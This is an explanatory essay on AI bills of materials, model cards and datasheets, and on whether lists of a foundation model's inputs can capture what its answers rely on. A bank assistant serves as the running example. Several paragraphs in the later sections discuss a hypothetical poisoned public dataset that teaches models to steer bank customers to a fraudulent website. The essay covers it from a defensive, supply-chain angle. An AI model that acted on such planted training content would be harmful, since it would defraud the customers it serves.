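# Can a List of Declared Inputs Describe What a Foundation Model Relies On?

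## What a model is built from and what it means to rely on something

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained by a developer on broad data and then adapted by other people to many uses. The most familiar are the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies that buy access to such a model, auditors and regulators all have reasons to ask what went into it. Developers usually answer with a list of data sources, earlier models, instructions and connected tools. A declared inventory is any published list of this kind, such as a model card, a datasheet or a bill of materials.

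A parts list suits a product whose parts stay recognizable after assembly, but training a foundation model turns trillions of words into billions of numerical parameters in which the original text is no longer recognizable. Much of what the model later produces comes from those parameters, and a list of inputs describes their origin only in outline. It is therefore an open question whether such a list can describe what the model relies on, and people disagree partly because they use "relies" in different senses.

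### A bank's assistant and its four lines

Suppose that a bank offers its customers a chat assistant and publishes this inventory for it:

- Base model: a language model from an outside developer, with its name and version
- System prompt: two pages of instructions from the bank
- Document store: the bank's fee schedules and account terms
- Search tool: live web search

A customer about to visit Japan asks what it will cost to withdraw 50,000 yen from a cash machine, and what to do if the machine offers to charge the card in pounds. The software around the model assembles a text. It puts the system prompt at the top and adds a description of the search tool, the customer's question, and a passage from the fee schedule. A retrieval program picked this passage from the document store because it resembles the question. The model processes the text and produces a search request for the exchange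 rate. The software runs the search and appends the result, and the model writes its answer. At 200 yen to the pound, the withdrawal comes to £250, and the bank adds 2.5 percent, or £6.25. The customer should decline the machine's offer, because the machine's operator sets that exchange rate and it is usually poor, and should tell the bank the travel dates before leaving.

A model's context is everything it receives when it answers. Three of the bank's four lines work only by adding text to it. The system prompt is the part of the context that the assistant's operator writes to open every conversation. *System prompts*, a page in the documentation of the AI developer Anthropic, says that it is typically used to supply current information, such as the date, and to encourage habits, such as a particular format for computer code. It can also supply facts that training could not have. Willison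 (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about two sister models, whose service Anthropic had suspended in June 2026 because of US export controls. The suspension came after the model's training data ended, and according to the passage, Claude knows of it "only from this notice". Tools also enter the context as text, through written descriptions of what each one does. Willison found these descriptions missing from the prompt that Anthropic had published for an earlier model.

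The remaining line, the base model, contributes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does with any context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its weights alone, with no document in its context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes retrieval as a supplement to this knowledge, which is often incomplete or out of date. Retrieval adds to parametric knowledge without replacing it, so most parts of the bank's answer could have come from more than one source.

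| Part of the answer | Obvious source | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| A fee of 2.5 percent | Document store | Weights, if the training data included the bank's website |
| 200 yen to the pound | Search tool | Weights, with a rate from before training ended |
| The sums of £250 and £6.25 | Weights | None on the list |
| Decline the machine's conversion | Weights | Document store, if the account terms carry the same warning |
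| Tell the bank the travel dates | System prompt | Weights, as a habit from customer-service text |

The wording of an answer does not show which source the model used. A fee of 2.5 percent looks the same whether it came from this year's schedule or from a web page that a crawler copied three years ago. The sources may also disagree. Augenstein distinguishes a conflict between the context and the weights from a conflict inside the weights, which arises when the training data contains contradictory versions of a fact. If the bank once charged 2 percent and the training data includes both old and new price lists, the model may switch between the two figures when no document in the context states the fee, and sometimes even when one does.

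### What the line "base model" stands for

Pretraining is the largest stage of building a model. It starts from weights that contain nothing useful. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next in the text more probable. After this has been repeated over trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, arithmetic, facts such as the name of Japan's currency, and much else.

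*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of the process. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. Its finished weights, some 379 billion numbers, take up 758 gigabytes. The team released 21.6 terabytes of training data for the family, more than 28 times as much. A model can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, but the weights file is too small to hold the whole collection, and it contains no index linking a weight to the pages that shaped it.

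Later stages adjust the pretrained model. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on more selective material. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this meant another 1.9 trillion tokens, with longer documents and more reasoning and code. Post-training turns the result into an assistant. The K2 team trained separate copies of the model in five domains, including search and tool use, and rewarded attempts that an automatic checker scored as successful. It then merged the copies into one set of weights and trained the merged model further on demonstrations. Post-training uses relatively little data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model family Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stages and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training made up less than one percent of the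 total. Even so, post-training does much to determine whether the bank's assistant answers a question politely or merely continues it.

Developers may describe all this only briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data in one sentence, as a proprietary blend of openly available web material, datasets from public and private sources, and "synthetic data generated by other models". Because other models generated some of the training data, the bank's line "base model" may stand for several models.

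Synthetic data are training texts that a model wrote. K2-Horizon's pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, most of which the team did not check. The team did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated programs. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound reasoning, and that strict checking would discard these and make the data less varied. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 8 trillion synthetic pretraining tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Solar Open team generated worked reasoning for mid-training with its own earlier model and several openly available ones.

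An upstream model can also shape a downstream one without writing any of its training text. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) give an example in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* involving SmolLM3, a small open model. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded web pages for their educational value. A classifier trained on those grades selected the pages for a mathematics dataset, and SmolLM3 trained on that dataset. SmolLM3's model card names the dataset but not Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues count Llama as a direct dependency because it affected SmolLM3's weights. They reserve "indirect" for models that influenced only the developers' decisions, for instance by judging a trial of two data mixes.

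*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) distinguishes 13 ways one dataset or model can feed into another, and its hand-drawn map of Olmo 3's ancestry has 681 nodes. Some of the links it records were accidental. For example, an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that originated in Claude 3's output, because that output had appeared on the web and was then included in the new training data. An inventory written beforehand would not have listed Claude 3 as an input, because the developers did not know it was one.

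### Reliance as the result of a change

None of this yet shows which inputs matter to a given answer. The usual way to give that question a definite meaning is to ask about a change: an output relies on an input if the output would have been different had someone changed the input or left it out. For a language model the output can be written as

y = f(w, c)

where c is the context, w stands for the weights, and f is the computation that turns the two into an answer. The weights have a history of their own:

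w = train(D, recipe, seed)

Here D is the training data. The recipe covers the developer's choices, such as the size of the model and the order of the stages. The seed fixes the random elements of training, namely the initial weights and the order of the examples.

We can test reliance on a document by keeping w fixed and changing c. The bank edits the fee schedule to read 4 percent and asks the same question again. If the assistant now gives a fee of £10, its answer relied on the schedule. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so two answers may differ even when neither w nor c has changed. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, account for this with repeated trials. They start from an answer that agrees with a piece of information in the context, remove that information, and ask the question four more times. They classify the information as influential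 if the same answer comes back at most once, and as not influential if it comes back three or four times. They don't score an even split.

Removing a document and editing it can lead to different conclusions about whether a model relies on it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the capital of France and instruct it to follow a relevant document even where it contradicts the model's own knowledge. When the document names Paris, the model answers "Paris". When an irrelevant sentence about snow replaces it, the model still answers "Paris", now from its weights, so the removal test finds no reliance. When the document names Tokyo, the model answers "Tokyo", so the editing test shows that the document determined the answer even when it named Paris. Zhou and colleagues knowingly accept the removal test's result, since they define information that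 only confirms what the model would have answered anyway as non-influential. That suits their purpose, which is to tell a user whether an answer adds independent support to the user's own suggestion. The bank, however, needs to know that the assistant will follow the schedule when the fee changes, so it should edit the document, even in a year when the weights happen to contain the right figure.

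To test reliance on a training example, someone has to alter D, and D acts only through training. Let z be one example, say an archived copy of the bank's price list, and let m measure something about the finished model, such as how often it gives a fee of 2.5 percent with no document in its context. The comparison is then between

the average of m over models from train(D, recipe, seed)

and

the average of m over models from train(D without z, recipe, seed)

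where both averages run over many seeds. A single model on each side would not do. As Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out, two training runs on identical data generally end in different models, so a difference between one model with z and one without it may be luck. They argue that even the average can mislead. In a small curve-fitting task they found an example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of separately trained models scatter much more widely. They therefore define influence as a difference between two whole distributions of trained models, of which the difference in averages is one special case.

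The test therefore describes a population of hypothetical models, while a bank would naturally ask about the one model it has bought. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes these two problems. Most methods for tracing behavior to training data predict how a new model would behave on average after retraining. Finding an example's effect on one particular model requires, in the notation above, keeping the seed the same while D changes.

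The training test is also far more expensive than the document test. The document test takes one more query, or a handful if the tester wants to rule out chance, while the training test takes at least one more training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter version of the model occupied 1,024 graphics processors for about 56 days, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Ten such runs with an example and ten without it would cost $55 million and would test only that example. They would very likely show no effect, because a web page of any importance has near-copies elsewhere in the data, and the model could learn the same content from those. Removing all the copies together might change a great deal. Reliance on training data thus depends on how much of the data counts as one input, a choice that hardly arises with a single fee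 schedule in the context.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call retraining for this purpose "prohibitively expensive", and researchers mostly estimate its outcome with methods that need less computation. Only someone who has the data and the recipe can retrain the model at all. The bank can change the inputs on three lines of its inventory in an afternoon and see how the answers change. It can also swap the base model, listed on the remaining line, for another, but this will only show that the assistant depends on its base model, which was already known. The bank cannot change the price list, the rephrased web page or the upstream model that went into making the base model.

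### Three questions in one word

In everyday use, "the assistant relies on X" may answer any of three questions.

What a model was made from is a historical question, and the answer is fixed once training ends. The answer includes material that left no trace in the model's behavior. How far back to trace the inputs is a matter of convention, as the treatment of indirect dependencies shows, but under a given convention the question has a true answer even if no one recorded it. A lawyer checking whether a license restricts the model's use is asking this question.

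Across all the questions people might ask it, the system as it stands can draw on the parametric knowledge in the model's weights, everything in the document store, whether or not a search ever retrieves it, and whatever the web search can reach. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this by asking a model the same questions under three conditions: with its weights alone, with a fixed collection of documents, and with live retrieval. The differences between the scores indicate how much each source adds, but not where any single answer came from.

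Only the change-based definition addresses the question of what the model used to produce a particular output, and the result holds for that one output in one context. A customer who was charged the wrong fee, and the employee who has to find out why, need this answer and can do little with the other two.

The three can easily differ. The bank's old price list may have been in the training data without the model being able to recall it. The model may be able to recall the fee and still take it from the schedule. The schedule may be in the store, but if the retrieval program picks the wrong passage, the assistant may produce an equally official-looking fee from its weights. The entries in the bank's inventory also describe different things. "Base model" describes part of the system's history, while "document store" and "search tool" describe what is available to it. "System prompt" comes closest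 to describing what the assistant uses, since that text is present in every conversation, but its presence doesn't show that the assistant uses it.

People hold three main views on the value of declared inventories, and they tend to have different questions in mind. Some think developers can list a model's inputs completely, or nearly so, and that the list is useful for tracing faults, obligations and responsibility. Others think no list of inputs, however complete, can describe what a model relies on, because reliance is a relation between inputs and outputs that training creates and that varies from one question to the next. Still others, more practically, think a list is valuable only to the extent that outsiders can check it, so each line should count only as far as some test could show it to be false or incomplete.

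## The view that a complete list is possible and useful

The main inventory formats come from industries where parts lists already work. Datasheets began in electronics, and bills of materials began in manufacturing and reached AI by way of software. Supporters of using these formats for AI systems point to what a buyer or regulator can do with a list, and they assume very little about how a model arrives at an answer.

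### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A datasheet describes a single dataset. When Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the format, they pointed out that every electronic component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset at all. Their questions fall into seven groups:

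- Motivation: who made the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid for it
- Composition: what the records are, how many there are, and whether they are a sample of something larger
- Collection process: how, when and by whom the data was gathered, and whether the people in it consented
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data
- Uses: what the dataset is good for, and what nobody should use it for
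- Distribution: who may have it, and under what license
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions

Several questions concern dependencies. Creators should state whether the dataset relies on outside resources, such as websites or other datasets, and whether those will stay the same. They should also state whether any information attached to the records is inferred, such as a model's guess at a text's language. A careful answer about inferred information would have revealed that Llama graded the web pages used for SmolLM3's mathematics data.

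Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to fill in the datasheet by hand so that they think about what they are collecting. They say a datasheet is not meant for tracking provenance or versions, and is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". In their trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the designers spread them over the other sections. The designers also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones, on the advice of lawyers.

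Later writers on documentation mostly build on this form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no organization should admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that good security documentation needs only a few more questions.

A model card describes a trained model in one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, gave it nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Most of these concern how well the model performs, and for which groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the training data section "may not be possible to provide in practice". Where the data is proprietary, they ask only for basic details,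 such as how different groups are represented in it.

The two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describe training data incompletely. The card for a program that detects smiles in photographs lists a single public collection of celebrity pictures as training data. Another line mentions that the network was first pretrained for face recognition, but the card does not name the data used for that stage. The card for a program that scores how toxic a comment is describes its training data as proprietary and mentions online forums such as those of Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

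System cards are much longer. Developers publish them with new AI systems, mostly to report tests of capabilities and safety. There is no common template, so each developer decides what to include. Anthropic's one-sentence description of its training data comes from a system card. A system card can therefore cover a model's behavior in detail but include little about its inputs.

### The G7 agencies' form

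Unlike datasheets and both kinds of card, which are documents for people to read, a bill of materials is a structured file that software can search. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners define the version for ordinary programs. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes a nested inventory of a program's components, each of which may have components of its own. Whoever compiles the list gives each component's name, version, producer, license and identifier, among other things.

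In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, published an extension of this format, *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*. It is voluntary and has 50 entries, which the agencies call elements, in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with what tool; a digital signature |
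| System level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, handling of user data, area of application |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, description, training methods, license |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Identity, content, provenance, sensitivity, license |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
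| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security benchmarks; uptime, speed and similar measures |

The table below shows the form filled in for the bank's assistant. It includes some inputs from further up the supply chain, such as a teacher model, which is a model whose outputs are used to train another (called distillation).

| Input | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Base model | The Models cluster |
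| Document store | "System components", whose examples include databases |
| Web search | "System data flow", which covers external services, and "Infrastructure software", which covers tools |
| System prompt | No element |
| Pretraining datasets | The Datasets cluster |
| Predecessor or teacher model | "Model description", as one example of lineage |
| Model that wrote synthetic data | "Dataset provenance", under methods of creation |
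| Model that graded or filtered data | "Dataset dependency relationship", under labeling and filtering tools |

The system prompt is the clearest gap. The G7 text uses the word "prompt" only in an example about defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. The bank could still declare its prompt as one of the system's other components, or treat it as a configuration file and put it in the ordinary software list, where CISA allows such files but doesn't require them. The form covers tools better. It has places for their names and connections, but not for the written description of a tool that the model receives in its context.

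The list includes predecessor and teacher models, but only as examples under "Model description", and the working group calls its examples illustrative. A general element for dependencies can record that one component largely derives from another. This fits a fine-tuned model and its base, but it is less clear that a developer would think of a teacher model in those terms. If a developer leaves the teacher out of the description, no empty field shows the omission, as one would for a missing license.

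The form also lacks an element for the end date of the training data. "Model timestamp" records the latest update to the model, which may be much later. The earlier date matters more for the bank because it limits which fees and exchange rates the weights could contain.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) support the idea of such a list and call the G7 text a valuable contribution, but they doubt that it can serve as a minimum. Its elements are optional, and some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies would fill them in differently. Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials, and the memo likewise starts with a small set of fields that everyone can supply. It suggests 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models. "Model lineage"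 has its own field, which would make a missing predecessor visible. The memo's draft contract clause goes further and requires suppliers to keep an inventory of software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services, but it also omits prompts.

### What a buyer can do with a list

Suppose a researcher discovers that a widely used public dataset contains malicious documents that teach models to recommend a fraudulent website when a customer asks about bank transfers. A bank with an AI assistant needs to know whether the assistant is affected. Without a list of the model's inputs, the bank has to ask its supplier, who may have to ask another supplier, while customers go on using the assistant. If the bank has a machine-readable list, it can search for the dataset's name in seconds, and so can every other company that uses a model trained on that dataset. CISA says that lists of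 software components speed up the response to a new vulnerability in this way. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice on the G7 text by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also gives a shorter response time as the main benefit.

A name may not show which dataset a supplier used, because datasets have nicknames and many versions. Both the G7 form and the memo therefore include a cryptographic hash or something equivalent. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. If the supplier's hash matches that of the tampered version, the supplier used that version. Friedman and Leiserson admit that hashes are awkward for very large or constantly changing collections, and would accept any other identifier that specifies the version in those cases.

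License checks use the same kind of lookup. A lawyer compares the license of each listed dataset and model with the intended use, and a single entry marked "non-commercial" may be enough to stop a purchase. Customers can also ask about suppliers. Friedman and Leiserson cite a US rule under which government contractors must certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies, and they imagine a European firm that wants to avoid models built on data collected outside a data protection regime. Good records let a supplier answer such questions easily instead of guessing.

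Lists also let buyers compare products. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would choose between models partly by their cards, and they showed how a new card can document a product's progress. The first version of the toxicity program performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Friedman and Leiserson argue that producers have an economic reason to stop using poor components when buyers can see where components come from.

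All of this works by matching names, versions, hashes and license terms, or by reading test results. The bank's lawyer does not need to know how the weights encode a fact, or which document determined which answer. The case for inventories therefore does not depend on anyone explaining how language models produce their answers.

Whether a complete list is possible depends on what people mean by "complete". Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the most useful fields will often be unavailable for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have the supplier record each gap as a "known unknown". CISA's rules for software are stricter. The author of a list must say whether a missing item is unknown or withheld, and a recipient may treat the list as incomplete if the author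 withholds essential information. The distinction matters for the bank's purchase because a supplier who is withholding information about training data might disclose it under a confidentiality agreement, which a supplier who doesn't have the information can't do. But a form with every provenance field marked "withheld" would be complete only in the sense that no field was left blank.

### Data too large to document

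An older argument makes documentation a condition for using data. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned that developers of language models were building up "documentation debt" by collecting undocumented datasets that were too large to document afterwards. It recommended including documentation in the cost of creating a dataset and collecting only as much data as could be documented within that budget. On this view, a developer who says that the training data is too large to list is giving a reason not to train on it.

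Bender and colleagues give examples that show why a bare list of sources would not satisfy them. The creators of one well-known web dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues argue that this must also have removed much writing by and for gay and transgender people. An entry reading "filtered web text" would be accurate but would not reveal that loss. In another case, researchers could count the 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, only because they had access to the data.

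How restrictive the rule is depends on what counts as thorough documentation. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains about 6 trillion tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 6 billion documents, and a person reading one every minute without stopping would need more than 11,000 years. A team can't document such a collection page by page, but it can record where each part came from, which filters it applied and what share each source contributes, and it can publish the data so that others can look for what the description misses. The rule permits very large models if that is enough, but it rules out every current foundation model if someone must have read the material. Bender and colleagues do not say which standard they mean, but their praise for the labor-intensive methods of historical archives suggests a demanding one.

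### Developers who release everything

Some developers have gone beyond a list and published the training data itself. *Dolma* (2024) describes an early large release, an English collection of 3 trillion tokens drawn from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias. The collection was made for the first OLMo models and published with the tools used to build it.

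The Olmo 3 release of 2025 is larger and covers more stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues published the whole pretraining mix and the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which they selected it. Two further pools, of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens, supplied the middle stages. The team also released the post-training data, the code, the training logs and copies of the model saved during training. An outsider can therefore see which data the team chose and which available data it left out.

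The Swiss Apertus project applied the same approach to a bigger model. *Apertus* (2025) reports training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, the first fully open model on that scale. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued its training on another 2 trillion tokens, now including images and audio, and trained an 8-billion-parameter version on another 4 trillion. Anyone can download all the training datasets, and a public list gives the version and license of each, so an auditor can fetch exactly the same data. The team also published the examples used in post-training, including responses written by other models and the preference judgments built on them.

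These releases disprove the claim that foundation models are too big for their developers to declare all their data. They are weaker evidence that any developer could do the same. The Apertus team trained only on openly available data and excluded material with restrictive licenses. A company that has paid a newspaper for its archive usually can't republish the archive, though it could still name the newspaper. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models perform worse than those whose developers publish only the weights. That gap may come partly from smaller budgets and partly from the data that open developers refuse to use. For a commercial developer, the obstacles are therefore secrecy and legal exposure more than size. Gebru and colleagues anticipated these obstacles when they warned that a datasheet might reveal proprietary information or invite lawsuits.

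Even a full release does not produce a full list by itself. Ettinger and colleagues say that their release of Olmo 3 includes every dependency needed to build the model, yet Hong and colleagues still had to map its ancestry by hand. The release did give outsiders the material to draw such a map, as well as text to search for the origins of an answer.

### A library can be replaced

The comparison with software is the strongest part of the case for AI bills of materials and also the easiest to attack. When a programmer finds a security flaw in a software library, the library's maintainers publish a corrected version. Each company searches its component lists for the faulty version and rebuilds any program that uses it with the corrected one. Rebuilding removes the old code, and the rest of the program usually works as before.

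Only the first half of this procedure works for the poisoned dataset. Nobody can remove the dataset's contribution from a trained model, because nothing links the model's weights to particular pages. Deleting the dataset from the developer's servers doesn't change the model. To get a model that never learned from the dataset, the developer would have to retrain without it, which would cost millions of dollars for a model like the largest Olmo 3. Anything cheaper, such as further training or filtering the output, leaves a model that did learn from the poisoned documents.

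Apertus is an example of the asymmetry. When a website owner tells crawlers to stay away, the project also drops pages that a crawler copied years ago. This works well when the owner objects before training. But version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.0, so an owner who objected between the two could keep pages out of the new training data, while whatever the model had learned from them in its first 15 trillion tokens remained in the weights.

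Defenders of inventories reply that a list is meant for tracing inputs, not for removing them or predicting a model's behavior. Friedman and Leiserson write that a bill of materials shows "what an AI system is built from" but cannot fully capture how the system behaves at a given moment, especially when it retrieves documents and uses tools. The G7 agencies likewise say that a list is not sufficient alone and must be connected to other security tools. The original analogy with electronics has a similar limit. Gebru and colleagues observe that components end up in systems whose behavior "may be far removed from the roles of the components themselves", yet engineers still find datasheets useful.

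A software bill of materials does not predict behavior either. A program may include a faulty library and never run the faulty part, so suppliers use separate security advisories to state whether a flaw in a listed component affects a particular product. Anyone who faults an AI bill of materials for not showing whether a component affects behavior is holding it to a higher standard than software engineers apply to their own lists.

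CISA and the G7 agencies also compare their lists to a list of ingredients, and this comparison suits a trained model better than the one with replaceable libraries. A bakery can't take contaminated flour out of a baked loaf, but if it knows which loaves contain the flour, it can withdraw them and bake the next batch with different flour. Similarly, the bank can't remove a poisoned dataset from its base model, but it can stop using the model and switch to one whose list does not include the dataset.

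The reply is weakest at that last step, which depends on what the absence of an entry means. If a software list omits a faulty component, CISA expects the recipient to be able to conclude that the fault does not affect them. A model's list does not support that conclusion, because the poisoned documents may have near-copies in another web collection under a different name. They may also have reached the model through the output of an earlier model, as Claude 3's falsehoods reached Claude 4 through the web. A developer who honestly lists every dataset therefore still cannot promise the bank that the model's weights contain nothing from the fraudulent website.

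## The view that no list of inputs can state reliance

Some critics think that a list of inputs would fail to describe what the model relies on even if the developer traced and included every copy of the fraudulent pages. An inventory describes the training data D and perhaps the recipe, whereas reliance depends on how the finished weights w respond to a context c. Training produces those weights, and nobody can work out the result by reading the list. The evidence for this view comes mostly from experiments in which researchers trained many models and compared them.

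### One list, many models

The most direct argument starts from the randomness of training:

1. If a list states what a model relies on, two models with the same list rely on the same things.
2. Two models with the same list can draw on different parts of the data to answer the same question.
3. Therefore the list does not state what either model relies on.

Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data, which includes the bank's old and new price lists, but uses different random seeds. With no document in the context, the first model gives the old fee of 2 percent and the second gives the new fee of 2.5 percent. Removing the old price list from the training data would have changed the first model's answer, and removing the new one would have changed the second's, yet both models have the same inventory.

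Controlled experiments show that seeds have such effects. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All fifty runs used the same code, settings and collection of English text, and runs of the same size differed only in their seed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar from run to run, apart from two runs that went wrong during training. The individual answers varied far more, so the models got similar scores by answering different questions correctly. By the end of training, agreement between runs was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If a question has four options and the answers are evenly spread, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option about 62 percent of the time.

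Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of the same models across seeds to find where they differ. For common words and grammatical words such as "the", the probabilities became very similar during training. For rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start, when every model gave all tokens about the same probability. A particular bank's cash machine fee is rare content, so a model's predictions about it are probably among those that depend most on the seed.

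These models are very small by current standards. The largest has 410 million parameters, and K2-Horizon's largest model has about 900 times as many. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converged again faster in the later part of training, so the effect may shrink with size. The evidence from somewhat bigger models is mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models with different seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly between seeds, even when only the initial weights changed and the data order stayed fixed. Models with similar averages can also differ more on individual tests. The 3-billion-parameter models' scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points.

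A list may also omit other choices that affect a model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that the proportions in which developers mix their sources substantially affect performance. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that presenting the same data in a different order improved small models' handling of one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average. The new order did not raise accuracy in general, and the gain disappeared at 410 million parameters. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that individual predictions also changed with the random seed when developers trained an existing model further.

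LeDoux (2026), an independent researcher, reports the most extreme result on training order in *The Order Is The Message*. LeDoux trained small networks on a problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), using 0.3 percent of the possible inputs. Networks that saw the examples in the same order on every pass reached 99.5 percent accuracy on new problems, while a network that saw them reshuffled on each pass reached 0.30 percent. This effect may not carry over to language models, which see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, but it shows that one model can learn a task while another trained on identical data does not.

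One good reply from defenders of inventories is to lengthen the list. A developer can record the proportions, order, settings and seed as well as the data, and that record determines the weights, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The longer list specifies the model but doesn't describe what it relies on, because a reader who wants to know which fee the model will give still has to run the training and query the result.

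The other reply is that the argument applies much less to broad kinds of data than to single answers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated which kinds of text contributed most and least to training, and the pattern was largely the same across seeds and data orders. The main exception was one of the two runs that van der Wal and colleagues had identified as abnormal. Seeds also matter little when the data strongly favors one rule. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models learned a known rule of thumb from number theory, and pairs of them agreed on average on 99.2 percent of test answers, although their weights were very different. A list may therefore support the claim that a model relies heavily on scientific papers, but it can't support the claim that the model's answer about the bank's fee relies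 on the new price list.

### Different lists, similar models

The converse argument starts from models that behave alike despite having different inputs:

1. If lists state what models rely on, a difference between two lists shows a difference in reliance.
2. Models with different lists can behave in the same way.
3. Therefore a difference between two lists need not show any difference in reliance.

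In the clearest demonstration, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues divided a collection of celebrity photographs into sets with no picture in common and trained a separate image generator on each. These generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a face appears. When each set held about 100,000 photographs, two generators that started from the same noise produced nearly identical faces, even though lists of their training photographs would have had no entry in common.

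However, the two lists would have been the same if they had named collections instead of individual photographs, because every photograph came from one source. In the experiment, the choice of individual photographs hardly mattered once there were enough of them, and in that case the name of the collection may be the more informative entry. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar result for language models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. Drawing a different selection of documents from the same web collections changed average scores about as little as changing the seed did, with a standard deviation of at most 0.56 percentage points.

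A model built from entirely different sources is a harder test for defenders. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled text from 30 public domain or openly licensed sources and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. The models were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models with similar training budgets on more than half of the tests, but did worse on two tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work that links good scores on one of these two tests to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in their collection. In this case, the difference between the lists did show up in behavior, roughly where a careful reader might have expected it.

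Lists may also differ less than they appear to. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that five families of large models all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that three of them, GPT, Llama and PaLM, also share Wikipedia and collections of books. Commercial models may also behave less alike than people think. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined a well-known claim that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests. They found that much of the measured similarity arose just because the models were answering the same request. Some remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the larger claim is true.

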